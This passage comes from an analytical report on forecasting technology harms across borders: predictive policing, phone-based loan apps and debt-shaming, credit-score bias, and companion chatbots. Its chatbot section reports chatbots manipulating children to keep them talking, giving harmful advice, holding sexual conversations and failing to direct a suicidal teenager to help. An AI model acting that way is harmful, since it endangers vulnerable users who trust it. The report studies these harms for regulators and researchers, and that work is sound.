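| Pittsburgh | Places with serious violent crime | Randomised | 34% drop in temporary hot spots, 24% in long-standing ones |
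| Chicago | People likely to be involved in shootings | Compared with similar people | No change in listed people's risk of being shot; more arrests for shootings |
| Baden-Württemberg, Germany | Burglaries soon after and close to an earlier one | Pilot of about six months | At most a moderate effect, hard to separate from other causes |
| Netherlands | Crime in 125-metre squares | Pilot in a few police teams | No clear effect on crime |

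Percentages in this field can mislead because the boxes are so small. Philadelphia's 31% reduction amounted to three crimes prevented over three months, which implies that about ten would have happened otherwise. A few more or fewer burglaries would have changed the percentage substantially.

The two European systems, like PredPol, divide a map and look for places where crime will recur. They were designed at home, but their results were not clearly better. The Dutch police still extended theirs nationwide from 2017, while Baden-Württemberg later dropped PRECOBS. Pittsburgh, the most favourable case, used a simple moving average of past crimes to find long-standing hot spots, and that method caught more crime on average than the self-exciting type of model behind PredPol. A city that repeated Pittsburgh's patrols with different software might do equally well.

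The RAND researchers suspected that Chicago officers had used the list for leads after shootings, though it was meant to prevent them. That is a warning for anyone planning a list of people, but it has little bearing on whether a patrol car in a box marked on a map deters burglars.

At the National Academies' workshop, Youngsub Lee of University College London reported a review of 161 studies of place-based prediction. Only six tested the intervention in randomised field trials, and their results ranged from no effect to a moderate one. The other 155 applied algorithms to past data, which can show whether a forecast would have been right but not whether police could have used it.

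### How patrols produce their own evidence

The main harm people fear is that the software will send police back to wherever they have already been. Officers record crimes they come across, the records raise the forecast for that area, and the forecast brings more officers. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) models this with one officer and two regions, where the officer's destination depends on past counts of crime.

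Suppose an officer would find a crime on 60% of days in region A and on 50% of days in region B. Region A has about 55% of the crime, so it should get 55 of every 100 days. On average, the officer then records 33 crimes in A (55 × 0.6) and 22.5 in B (45 × 0.5), so A has 59% of the records. If the force keeps dividing each 100 days in proportion to the records from the previous 100, A's share of new records rises to 64% in the next round and keeps rising until the officer almost never visits B. A force that also counts older records will move more slowly in the same direction.

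The feedback loop in this example can arise without prejudiced officers. If the force has logged its patrols, it can easily correct for them by dividing each region's records by the days spent there, which gives the true rates of 33/55 = 0.6 and 22.5/45 = 0.5. The loop also depends on crimes that police discover. At least in the model, reports from victims do not rise just because an officer is nearby, so software that uses only accurate reports avoids the loop.

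### The Oakland simulation

In *To predict and serve?*, Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. Drug use is a convenient test because health surveys measure it independently of the police. They combined a national survey with a simulated population that matched Oakland's and found that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but two largely non-white and low-income areas had about 200 times as many recorded drug arrests as the rest of the city.

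The algorithm chose the places to patrol for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar. Lum and Isaac then assumed that extra patrols would raise recorded crime in the targeted places by 20%, and added those crimes to the algorithm's data. The algorithm assigned a steadily higher probability to crime being concentrated where it had already sent police.

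A critic in The Appeal's *The Truth About Predictive Policing and Race* pointed out that Oakland's police were not using PredPol, and said the company neither forecasts drug crime nor uses arrest data because it knows the results would be discriminatory. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* gives the researchers' reply. They said their data included reports that had not led to an arrest, and that records overstating crime in some places will distort the forecasts of any model that uses them without correction. They defended the choice of drug crime by saying it allowed a comparison with an outside source.

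Both sides are right about different claims. The simulation shows what the algorithm does with records of offences that police mostly find for themselves, but not that PredPol's customers used it that way. The 20% increase is an assumption. Yet the Eticas Foundation's *Predictive Policing Oakland, California* records that Oakland's police "implemented" the algorithm in 2015. A forecaster who built a reference class from such entries would count a simulated use as a real deployment.

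The company's defence depends on what data customers supply, and that can change when the software is exported. The Los Angeles trial covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which victims usually report. Kent's trial also covered violence and criminal damage. In The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race*, Lum and Isaac cite the writer Cathy O'Neil's account that Kent also used PredPol for nuisance crimes, and that the software kept suggesting the same places. The Markup found traces of uses even less like those in Los Angeles. One customer had PredPol predict oil theft in a Venezuelan oil field, and another had it predict protests in Bahrain, a use for which the Los Angeles trial provides no evidence.

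### Arrests in Los Angeles

Randomised trials in two cities offer some evidence on bias. In Pittsburgh, researchers found no sign that hot-spot patrols led to excessive arrests of minority residents, but officers made only four arrests in 20,000 patrols, according to Akpinar and colleagues. In Los Angeles, where there were more arrests to study, Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of people arrested between days when officers followed the software's map and days when they followed the analyst's. Total arrests in the divisions did not rise. Arrests inside the boxes marked on the maps roughly doubled under the software, but the software's boxes also contained more crime. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower under the software in the third, at 8.5% against 14.9% under the analyst.

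As The Markup noted, this shows at most that the software was no worse than the analysts, who may have sent officers disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods. Arrest data also leave out stops and searches. Brantingham and colleagues accept both limits, and warn that there may be reason for pessimism if a force uses data on arrests or discretionary offences.

The trial's design would also obscure any long-run feedback loop. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) object in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* that the trial did not examine where police end up after long use of the software. Police used either the analysts' map or the software's each day, chosen at random, and both maps drew on the same crime records. If a patrol using the software's map on Monday had distorted those records, Tuesday's analyst would have worked from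 the distorted records too, and the comparison would have understated the distortion.

Data from customers point to unequal targeting. The Markup analysed 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 American cities and counties. The technology news site Gizmodo had found the data unprotected online. In 20 of the 38 places, most white residents lived in areas that the software targeted less than the median area or not at all. The same was true of most Black residents in only four places. A study led by one of PredPol's founders found that if Indianapolis had used the algorithm, Latino residents would have faced patrols at two to four times the rate for white residents. PredPol's chief executive told The Markup that the company had not adopted the study's fairer version of the algorithm because it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

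That answer has some merit, because unequal victimisation can lead to unequal patrols. The Markup's analysis had no independent measure of crime, so it could not show how much of the inequality arose this way. It also could not show how often officers followed the predictions, because most departments refused to release the records.

### Baltimore and Bogotá

Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore, where police had begun to use predictive tools around 2018. They compared PredPol's published model with the older method of sending officers to recent hot spots, in eight settings that varied the number of officers, the type of crime and whether victims' reports counted. Both methods had feedback loops. PredPol was the most accurate in seven of the eight settings. In most settings, it also treated Black and white neighbourhoods more equally, on average, than the alternatives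 did. But its bias grew faster, so it might have become the worse choice over a longer period.

In some of the settings, the loop sent a growing share of officers to white neighbourhoods, the opposite of Oakland's result. The same mechanism recurred, but its direction depends on whose crimes the records overstate at the start. Neither simulation includes the possibility that patrols deter crime. If they do, marked boxes will produce fewer records over time, and the loop will be weaker than in either simulation.

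Akpinar and colleagues studied what happens when a model uses only victims' reports, the practice PredPol's defenders cite. They needed to know how many crimes go unreported in each part of a city, which few places measure. Bogotá's chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 residents and publishes some results by district. Depending on the district, 5% to 18% of residents were victims of crime in the first half of 2014, and 13% to 33% of victims reported it.

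The researchers simulated six years of crime to match those rates and trained a model like PredPol's on the reported crimes alone. Each day the model selected the 50 one-kilometre squares with the highest forecasts as hot spots. In Usaquén, which had the highest rate of victims and the lowest rate of reporting, it predicted only 20% as many hot spots as there were. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported, it predicted 126% as many. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed on average 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy before the model selected it.

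Like raw counts of AI incidents, the model's predictions mislead because the records depend on how much people report as well as on how much happens. The error occurs even without a feedback loop. A simple moving average made the same mistake, so changing the software would not help.

This mechanism may harm different people from those harmed in Oakland. Areas where residents report less crime because they distrust the police or expect nothing from them would get too few patrols, while areas that report more would get too many. Who reports varies by place. American research cited by Akpinar and colleagues found the highest reporting rate for assaults with a Black victim and a Black offender (44%, against 25% to 33% for other combinations). A forecaster who assumed that poor or minority districts always report less would sometimes predict too few patrols in districts that would get too many.

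### What another police force would have to measure

The finding that the model ranks places well transferred best, although the model beat the analyst in both Kent districts and only matched the analysts in Montevideo. Evidence of benefit held up less well, partly because the Los Angeles trial had not shown that the software reduced crime more than analysts did. The foreign evidence on bias is reason enough for a new force to check for two mechanisms, patrols that generate their own records and unequal reporting by victims, but it can't be used to estimate reliably how large the bias will be or which neighbourhoods it will affect.

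The force can fill several of these gaps before any officer acts on a forecast. It could repeat Kent's silent test, which took 58 days and one analyst, to find out whether the software forecasts better than the force's own staff. It could compare the ethnic make-up of the boxes the software picks with that of the boxes the analyst picks and of the places where victims live. It should also separate crimes that victims reported from crimes that officers came across, because the two affect a model differently. Correcting for the second kind requires a log of the time patrols spend in each place.

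Unreported crime is much harder to measure. Bogotá's survey reached about 530 people per district, of whom perhaps 70 had been victims. If 20% of those 70 had reported the crime, the margin of error would run from about 11% to 29%. Even exact district figures would not be enough. When Akpinar and colleagues corrected the forecasts with the true district rates, the model predicted about the right number of hot spots in many districts, but often in the wrong squares. Surveying each of the city's roughly 880 squares as thoroughly as the chamber surveyed a district would take more than 460,000 interviews.

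*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes a cheaper check that uses only police data to compare each area's pattern of records with those of similar areas. A force could use it to choose a few dozen squares to survey, but it cannot estimate how much crime is missing from the records.

Measuring the benefit would take a larger trial than anyone has run. A force with crime rates similar to those in Los Angeles would need about 2,500 days of data, counting each division's days separately, to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap found there between the software and the analysts at the usual 5% significance level. Los Angeles had only 510 days, counted the same way. A force with ten divisions could collect 2,500 in about eight months if it randomised the maps, recorded stops as well as arrests, and had enough officers to visit the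 boxes.

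## What carries a harm across a border? Credit scoring and loan apps

Police forces in Kent and Montevideo bought PredPol's software but used it with their own officers and crime records. Some consumer lending companies moved abroad themselves, taking their money, software and debt collection methods with them. A forecaster predicting where a lending abuse will appear next therefore has to ask whether it moves with the companies or arises wherever local conditions allow it.

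### Repayment records and phone contents

A credit bureau collects records of people's loans, credit cards and unpaid bills, and sells lenders a score based on those records. One common American score, VantageScore, predicts whether someone will fall at least 90 days behind on a payment. Bureau scores work poorly for people with few records, and in some countries most people have never borrowed from a bank.

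App lenders use the borrower's phone instead. The Center for Financial Inclusion, which researches financial services for poor people, describes software that reads call logs, contacts, locations, text messages and social media activity, then decides within minutes whether to lend between $5 and $100. *Digital credit providers, regulatory frameworks, and structural power* (Upadhyaya, Weitzberg and Bonyo, 2025) describes a variant in Kenya, where banks lend jointly with Safaricom, the telecoms company behind the mobile-money service M-Pesa, and score customers on their airtime and mobile-money transactions. Other lenders have no access to Safaricom's transaction records.

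Phone data can mislead lenders, and the Center for Financial Inclusion thinks this flaw is built into the model. Past repayments show who was willing to repay, not who could afford to. Suppose 100 people borrow and 30 of them can't afford the loan. If collectors frighten 20 of those 30 into repaying by skipping meals or borrowing elsewhere, the lender records 90 repayments. Software trained on those records will treat all 90 as good customers, including the 20 who couldn't afford the first loan.

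### How many lenders left China

China once had thousands of peer-to-peer platforms, which match people who have savings with people who want loans. After failures and fraud, the government tightened its rules in stages, and in December 2017 it imposed tough rules on online micro-lenders. TechNode (2019) reported that the number of platforms fell from almost 1,900 to 900 between May 2018 and May 2019, and that some of the remaining platforms were looking to India, Indonesia and Vietnam.

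Nobody seems to have counted how many lenders moved. Fintech Nexus' *Chinese Online Lenders Flock to SE Asia* (2018) reported, citing a Chinese newspaper, that more than 50 had operations abroad by January 2018. Some of them must have left before the December rules, which were only weeks old by then. The best evidence comes from Indonesia, where the financial regulator, OJK, blocks unregistered lenders and tries to trace them.

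| Date | Lenders examined in Indonesia | Share linked to China | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | 227 blocked platforms | 68% | OJK's tracing |
| September 2018 | 407 banned platforms | More than half | OJK's statement to Reuters |
| December 2018 | 47 registered lenders with traceable owners or funders | At least 38% | Company websites and funding records |
| January–February 2019 | 231 blocked platforms | About 10% | OJK's tracing |

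The September figure, from the Reuters investigation *A call to the boss* by Potkin, Zhang and Diela, implies at least 204 Chinese platforms, but one company can run several. One Chinese company had put six illegal apps on Google Play, and if every operator had done the same, 34 companies would account for all 204 platforms. The fall from 68% to 10% also does not show that Chinese lenders had left, because OJK traces platforms through their servers, which an operator can rent in another country. Potkin and colleagues describe owners hiding behind shell companies in Hong Kong and Singapore.

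The evidence linking the crackdown to the moves is better than the count. Mulia's *Indonesian fintech sector is burgeoning, but not without growing concerns* reports that the head of OJK's task force attributed the influx largely to tighter Chinese rules. Potkin and colleagues interviewed two businessmen who had organised tours of Indonesia for Chinese lenders since late 2017. They also found that Uang Express, a banned Indonesian lender, had the same logos and platform design as the Shanghai lender Miao Miao.

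The evidence is weaker for India and Kenya. *Digital Lending's Self-Regulation*, an article by the consulting firm Mondato, states that China's crackdown pushed predatory lenders into both countries, but gives no numbers. It calls two Kenyan apps, Okash and Opesa, Chinese-owned, while Upadhyaya and colleagues cite a report that Okash belonged to Opera, a Norwegian software maker. Both can be right, because a Chinese consortium bought Opera's browser business in 2016. In India, a researcher told Makol, a journalist writing in the Deccan Herald, that some apps ran on technology built by Chinese firms. Indian companies can also buy such technology, so this does not show who owned the apps.

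### Debt-shaming

Some lenders use the contact list on a late-paying borrower's phone to shame them, or threaten to. Context's *'Silicon Savannah' Kenya targets loan apps abusing customer data* describes a Nairobi taxi driver who borrowed about $72 for 14 days. As soon as the loan fell due, the lender threatened to have 50 of the driver's contacts called 20 times each, then rang the driver's wife and brother. In Indonesia, collectors called a borrower's supervisor at work and said the supervisor was the loan's guarantor. The employer suspended the borrower, who said she had never given the app her supervisor's contact details (APSN, a network that republishes Indonesian news, 2018). *How Platform-User Power Relations Shape Algorithmic Accountability* (2022), a study based on interviews with Indian borrowers, found that lenders analysed contact lists to guess who was close to the borrower,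 and sometimes guessed wrong.

In Kenya, the number of people using loan apps rose from 200,000 in 2016 to two million in 2019, according to central bank data cited by Context. Safaricom and a local bank had launched the country's first digital loan product, M-Shwari, in 2012, and researchers estimate that Safaricom and its partner banks control over 80% of digital lending. Their loans are cheaper than those from apps but still expensive. Upadhyaya and colleagues cite 2021 annual rates of 49% and 91% on two bank products, 180% at the American-backed apps Tala and Branch, and 442% at another lender.

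In a 2019 survey, 51% of Kenyan respondents said they had sold belongings, borrowed or cut back on food to repay a loan. Figures on default are less clear. The Center for Financial Inclusion reports 2.2 million Kenyans with delinquent loans, whereas Upadhyaya and colleagues report 2.2 million non-performing loans. The first figure would be more than a third of the six million Kenyans who have ever taken a digital loan, but the second could involve fewer people, since one person can have several loans.

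India's central bank set up a panel on digital lending in January 2021. The panel searched 81 app stores for words such as "instant loan" and found over 1,100 lending apps, more than 600 of them illegal, according to The Hindu. That is about 55% of the apps but not necessarily 55% of the loans, since some apps may have far more customers than others. The central bank's complaints portal received 2,562 complaints about digital lenders in the 15 months to March 2021 (Inc42's *RBI Spots 600 Illegal Lending Apps Out Of 1,100*), or about 170 a month. SaveThem, an Indian charity, told Makol that it took over 64,000 calls about harassment in 2021, or more than 5,000 a month, and linked 17 suicides to harsh debt collection. A forecast based only on the official complaints would predict a much smaller problem than one based on the charity's calls.

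Nigeria has by far the most apps in the only large technical comparison of loan apps across countries. In *The Cost of Convenience*, Akanji, Egele and Stringhini (2026) tested 435 Android loan apps from Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and the Philippines, including 191 that Nigeria's consumer protection agency had approved. Of those 191, 92 asked for access to data that Nigeria's rules forbid lenders to collect, such as contacts, photos or call logs. Asking for access does not prove misuse, but 37 apps across the five countries sent sensitive data to a server as soon as the user opened them and granted permission, before registration. The true number may be higher, because the researchers could not test what the apps did after registration without inventing borrowers.

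### Scoring the Kenya warning

The Center for Financial Inclusion ended its article on Kenya with a section titled "Today Kenya, Tomorrow…Everywhere". It warned that algorithmic lending could repeat the debt crises of microfinance faster and on a larger scale, and said the products were expanding into the Philippines, India and Indonesia. The article is undated but was probably published in 2019 or soon after, because it uses figures that Upadhyaya and colleagues trace to a 2019 report.

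| Market | Known before 2019 | Later evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Jakarta's legal aid group had 283 reports of harassment | Police were still pursuing illegal lenders in 2025 | Harassment was already happening, so not a forecast |
| India | Little official attention until late 2020 | Over 600 illegal apps; 64,000 calls to a charity in 2021 | Correct about abusive collection |
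| Philippines | No dated reports in these sources | Reports of suicides; 27 of 56 approved apps asked for forbidden data | Correct about abuse, if it began after the warning |
| Nigeria (not named) | No dated reports in these sources | 92 of 191 approved apps asked for forbidden data | Fits "everywhere", which almost any country would |

The warning therefore did well at predicting whether abuse would occur, although one of the three countries it named already had the problem. It gave no rate or deadline, so nobody can score it on those. Its central prediction, a crisis of unaffordable debt, is harder to confirm than its prediction about collectors, because the evidence from India and the Philippines concerns harassment and data access. Unlike the Kenyan survey, that evidence doesn't measure how many borrowers went without food.

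Kenya was also a worse place than China from which to forecast Indonesia's problems. Chinese platforms had already been using borrowers' contact lists to harass their families and friends, and Chinese lenders were openly planning where to go next. A forecaster could have learned more from those plans than from comparing national economies. In September 2018 a tour organiser told Reuters that his company was arranging trips to Vietnam. That November the Chinese-built app CashCash told Mulia that it was preparing to enter the Philippines, India and Vietnam. These announcements named two of the three countries in the Kenya warning, probably a year or so before it.

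### Harms of the score and harms of the business

A lender can harm people through its credit scoring, by refusing those who would have repaid or by judging some groups less accurately than others. It can also harm them by lending more than they can repay and by harassing them. The documented harm that recurred across countries came from these lending and collection practices. Reports of harassment come from China, Indonesia, Kenya and India, and in the study of Indian borrowers, collectors pursued debts as small as $27.

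Mistaken loan refusals may also have spread, but the evidence would not show it, because a rejected applicant cannot prove they would have repaid the loan, whereas a harassed borrower has the threatening messages. Some of the Indian borrowers said apps had rejected them without a proper explanation, but interviews cannot establish how many of these refusals were mistaken. In Kenya, lenders that reported to credit bureaus mostly reported only missed payments, so the bureaus became blacklists, and a small unpaid loan could block a borrower's access to a bank.

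One kind of harm can also lead to the other. In November 2025 an Indonesian official said that many people turned to illegal lenders after banks rejected them (APSN 2025). A bank's mistaken refusal can therefore push someone towards an illegal lender whose debt collector phones their employer.

### Unequal accuracy in American scores

Researchers have measured the harms of credit scoring most thoroughly in the United States. *How Costly is Noise* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) linked the credit files of 50 million people to mortgage and demographic records. It found that widely used credit scores were 7% to 9% less accurate at ranking minority and low-income mortgage applicants than at ranking others. To estimate how rejected applicants would have behaved, Blattner and Nelson looked at whether they repaid other debts, such as car loans.

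The gap came mainly from the data rather than the formula. Training a separate model for each group barely narrowed it, while differences in the files, such as fewer loans and shorter histories, explained about half of it. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose estimated risk of default is under 5%, and an applicant has a true risk of 2% in a group that averages 8%. With a full file, the lender might give the applicant's own record a weight of 80% and the group average 20%, for an estimate of 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 8% = 3.2%. With a thin file and a weight of 40% on the applicant's record, the estimate is 5.6%, and the lender rejects the same person. Blattner and Nelson estimate that equally precise scores would cut the gaps in approval rates by about half.

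*Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) uses census records, which identify each person's race directly. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black people fell seriously behind on a payment within four years, compared with 47% of white people. By this measure, the scores understate Black borrowers' risk. But among people with the same later repayment behaviour, Black people had received lower scores, which indicates bias in the opposite direction.

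Both results can hold at once. Imagine two groups of 100 people.

| | Given a high score | Of whom default | Given a low score | Of whom default | Share of repayers with a high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 8 (10%) | 20 | 10 (50%) | 72 of 82 (88%) |
| Group B | 40 | 8 (20%) | 60 | 36 (60%) | 32 of 56 (57%) |

At either score, people in group B default more often than people in group A. But among people who will repay, those in group B are much less likely to have a high score. If a lender lowered group B's scores to fix the first problem, it would make the second worse.

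American researchers still disagree about parts of this. Blattner and Nelson did not find the first kind of bias among mortgage applicants. VantageScore's own 2022 analysis did not find it either, but VantageScore inferred race from postcodes. Bakker and colleagues reproduced the result and showed that most of the discrepancy came from the postcode method.

### Would American evidence have predicted the SCHUFA ruling?

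After a bank refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, to disclose the data it held and delete entries the applicant considered wrong. SCHUFA gave the score and a general account of its method, but treated the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

On 7 December 2023 the EU Court of Justice rejected that argument. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) when a lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to sign a contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, nobody would have to explain the refusal, because the bank did not know how the score worked and the bureau would not count as having decided. The GDPR prohibits fully automated decisions with serious effects unless a contract requires them,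 the person explicitly consents, or a law with suitable safeguards allows them. In a separate judgment the same day, the court held that bureaus may not keep records of a person's release from insolvency debts for longer than the public register does. The German register kept them for six months, but SCHUFA had kept them for three years.

In February 2025 the court ruled on what the explanation must contain, in a case about the Austrian branch of the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Giving the customer a formula is not enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result may be. If the company claims a trade secret, a court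 or data protection authority has to weigh that claim against the customer's rights.

A forecaster would not have predicted this outcome from American evidence. The best American studies are about race and the accuracy of scores, while the German case was about which company had made a decision and what it owed the applicant. American law had dealt with part of that problem in the 1970s by requiring lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. A forecaster looking abroad for lawsuits about racial disparities would have missed a complaint that any rejected applicant could bring.

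The American work is more useful for forecasting how accurate German scores are. Its mechanism should carry over, because a recent immigrant to Germany has no German repayment history and therefore a thin file. The gap is unlikely to be the same 7% to 9%, partly because the records differ. In the United States the most common early delinquencies are unpaid phone and utility bills, followed by medical bills. Health insurance is compulsory in Germany, so medical debts should damage far fewer files there. The affected groups may also differ, since Bakker and colleagues cite a British study that found lending bias against immigrants and older people.

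SCHUFA could test this by comparing how accurately its scores rank people with long and short German credit histories. A test by ethnicity would be much harder, because German authorities, unlike the American census, do not record ethnicity, and VantageScore's experience with postcodes shows that a substitute can give the wrong answer. The ruling would not remove such a gap, because an explanation helps someone whose file contains a mistake but does little for someone whose file is nearly empty.

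### What carried the debt-shaming

The spread of debt-shaming has at least four possible explanations, and they lead to different forecasts.

| Explanation | Where it predicts harm next | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders moved | Wherever lenders from the source country are setting up | Chinese share of banned Indonesian platforms; the tours | Local and American-backed lenders also face accusations |
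| Weak licensing | Wherever lenders can operate without a licence | Hundreds of unregistered lenders in Indonesia and India | Many licensed apps also ask for forbidden data |
| App stores | Wherever stores let lenders read contacts | Most borrowers use Android; loan apps are easy to publish | Banned apps reappear elsewhere |
| Demand from borrowers | Wherever banks turn many people away | Over a billion Indians lack formal credit | Explains the borrowing but not the harassment |

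Migrating lenders explain the harms in Indonesia best and those in Kenya least well. Kenya's heavy digital borrowing began with a local bank. Upadhyaya and colleagues report that the Financial Times linked Tala and Branch, both backed by Silicon Valley investors, to debt collectors known for harassment. In India, a borrower told Makol that agents for CASHe, a Mumbai company founded in 2016, harassed his employer until he left his job. CASHe did not answer Makol's questions and has not been charged with a crime. If the allegation is true, a lender from outside China used the same methods as Chinese lenders.

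A licence by itself seems to make little difference to what data an app asks for. Nigeria, Pakistan and the Philippines publish lists of both approved and struck-off lenders. When the figures from Akanji and colleagues for these countries are combined, 128 of 255 approved apps and 47 of 93 struck-off apps asked for data that national rules forbid, or about 50% of each group. The combined figures partly hide differences between countries, since struck-off apps did so more often in Nigeria and approved apps did so more often in the other two. Kenya's 2021 law had limited reach for other reasons. By March 2024 the country's central bank had licensed 51 of 480 applicants and was letting the rest operate while they waited, and the law did not cover loans from Safaricom and its partner banks.

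The specific rules that licensed apps must follow may matter more than whether they are licensed. Only 4 of Indonesia's 52 approved apps asked to read contacts, although 21 asked for a precise location. The Indonesian industry body, which every registered lender has to join, limits the data that members' apps can read. In the Philippines, 27 of 56 approved apps asked for contacts or account lists. This comparison covers two countries, counts slightly different permissions in each, and excludes illegal apps, which caused much of the harm in Indonesia.

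App stores can act in several countries at once. Google banned loan apps from reading contacts in 2023 and removed 93 more apps after Akanji and colleagues reported them. But its policy still allows apps to read call logs, which reveal whom a borrower talks to most. In Nigeria, 23 approved apps that complied with Google's policy asked for call logs in breach of national rules. Lenders can also leave Google's store. Calls to SaveThem rose by 31% in 2021, although CASHe's chief executive told Mondato that year that abusive lenders had mostly disappeared after Google removed over 200 apps in January. Publicity may explain some of the rise, but the rise does not suggest that the problem had gone away.

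Harassment complaints per 10,000 loans, recorded by month and by lender in several countries, could separate these explanations. If migrating lenders carry the harm, Chinese-owned apps should have a higher rate than local apps in the same country and month. If app stores matter most, the rate should have fallen in every country soon after Google's 2023 ban, including countries that had not changed their laws. If licensing matters most, the rate should fall at different times, as each country starts to enforce its own rules. If demand matters most, the rate should rise when banks reject more applicants, whoever owns the apps.

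Regulators could start with Kenya, where the central bank knows which lenders it has licensed and the data commissioner investigates complaints about them. But Upadhyaya and colleagues found that data on non-bank lending was not available. Without the number of loans each lender makes, nobody can yet tell whether a lender with 500 complaints has harassed one borrower in ten or one in ten thousand.

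## Are early adopters a guide when everyone gets the product at once? Chatbots, sexual deepfakes and jobs

Chinese lenders talked openly about which countries they would enter next, so regulators in those countries could have studied the lenders' record before they arrived. Makers of chatbots and image generators give no such notice, and people in most countries can use a new product within days of its release on a website or in an app store. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate in the second *International AI Safety Report* that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week.

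When a product launches everywhere at once, the probability of adoption is close to 1 in almost every country, unless the government blocks it or the company withdraws it. Exposure still varies widely: according to Bengio and colleagues, more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but the share is probably below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Age limits, laws and labour markets differ too. The product also changes everywhere at once, so a year-old record of harm may come from a version that nobody uses any more. For example, the estimated share of harmful chatbot replies to suicidal users nearly halved between 2024 and 2025.

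When a product is released everywhere at once, the first country to see a harm may also just be the one with more users. Suppose a chatbot leads to one death a year for every million users, wherever they live. A country with 20 million users would expect 20 deaths a year, and a country with 160,000 users would expect one about every six years. The larger country would look like an early adopter whose troubles had not yet reached the smaller one, although people in both had started using the chatbot on the same day and ran the same risk. A few years without a death in the smaller country would not show that its users were safer.

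### American deaths and Australian rules

Companion chatbots imitate a friend, a partner or a fictional character. The best-known harm linked to one is the death by suicide of a 14-year-old American boy, who had spent several months in a relationship with a character on Character.AI. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,331 reported incidents involving children. They attribute the harm in this case mainly to a design that encouraged the boy to treat the chatbot as a person, and add that the service did not direct him to help when he showed signs of self-harm. His mother's case against the company was settled in January 2026 (UTS, 2026), so no court ruled on whether the chatbot caused his death.

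Australian officials cited the case long before that. In February 2025 the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, published an advisory that linked heavy use of unsafe chatbots to self-harm and gave the American boy's death as an example. The advisory relied on unspecified "recent reports" for its claim that some children were using chatbots for hours a day. Jason Clare, the education minister, later told reporters that "the children have done this overseas", according to SBS's *AI 'supercharging' bullying, minister warns*.

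In September 2025 the regulator registered industry codes that require chatbot providers to keep sexual and self-harm material away from children. Companies that breach a direction to comply risk penalties of up to A$49.5 million. eSafety's announcement, *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide*, mentions "anecdotal reports" of children as young as 10 talking to companions for up to five hours a day. The American cases were not the only reason for the codes. The regulator had told the industry to draft stronger protections for children in July 2024, three months before the Florida lawsuit became public, and the codes also cover app stores, gaming services and pornography sites.

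Better local evidence came afterwards. In October 2025 the regulator ordered four AI companion companies to explain their safeguards, and in February and early March 2026 it surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17. The survey closed five days before the codes took effect for AI services, so it is a useful baseline.

Herbert, Lister and colleagues (2026), who report the survey in *Talking to machines*, found that 78% of the children had used an AI assistant such as ChatGPT and 8% had used a companion. Among those who had used either, 20% reported at least one potentially harmful interaction:

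- 13% said a chatbot had tried to control them, most often by trying to keep them talking.
- 6% had received harmful advice. This includes 4% whom a chatbot had told it was okay to do something that might hurt them or be bad for their body.
- 7% of the teenagers had received nude or sexual images or had sexual conversations, though the survey did not ask who started them.

Australia has about 2.5 million children in this age group. If 79% of them have used either kind of chatbot, as in the sample, the 4% of users would be roughly 79,000 children. The category is wide, since something "bad for your body" might be a crash diet or a late night. The sample came from a commercial panel of survey volunteers, and children may hide their use of companions from the parents who signed them up.

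The survey also could not measure the harm that had prompted the warnings, because only about 156 of the children had ever used a companion. At the hypothetical rate of one death per million users a year, even a survey of every child in Australia would probably miss the harm. The figures combine assistants with companions, so they do not show which kind of chatbot did more damage.

The companies' answers are more useful for checking the mechanism. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* covers four services from July to September 2025. None had robust age checks. Three of them (Chai, Chub AI and Nomi) did not direct users to help when they detected self-harm in what users typed. Jiao and colleagues identified the same gap in the American case. Chai, however, said it sent such messages to a separate model that offered resources. The regulator did not test any of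 the companies' claims.

Character.AI, the company in the American case, referred users to help, but three other services did not. A regulator would have found those three by looking for the mechanism behind the harm, but would have missed them by using the American record to single out Character.AI. Chub AI responded to the regulator's questions by withdrawing from Australia. Character.AI said it had made, or planned to make, changes including limits on open-ended chat.

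British evidence suggests why the same chatbot may do more harm in some places than others. Samaritans' *AI Chatbots* (2026), a briefing by a suicide prevention charity, says people often turn to chatbots because of long waits for treatment on the National Health Service. A country with quick access to therapists might have fewer users who depend on a chatbot in a crisis. Internet Matters (2025) found that 16% of vulnerable British children used chatbots because they wanted a friend. A forecaster could reasonably measure how many such children a country has, and how much other help they have, before applying an American harm rate there.

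National regulators may also see only a small share of a service's users. In January 2026 Ofcom, the British media regulator, began investigating the age checks on a companion service run by Novi Ltd. SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026) reports that the service had between 100,000 and 300,000 monthly users in Britain and nearly 6.5 million worldwide, so more than 95% of the people who might be harmed lived outside Britain.

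### From a Spanish school to Grok

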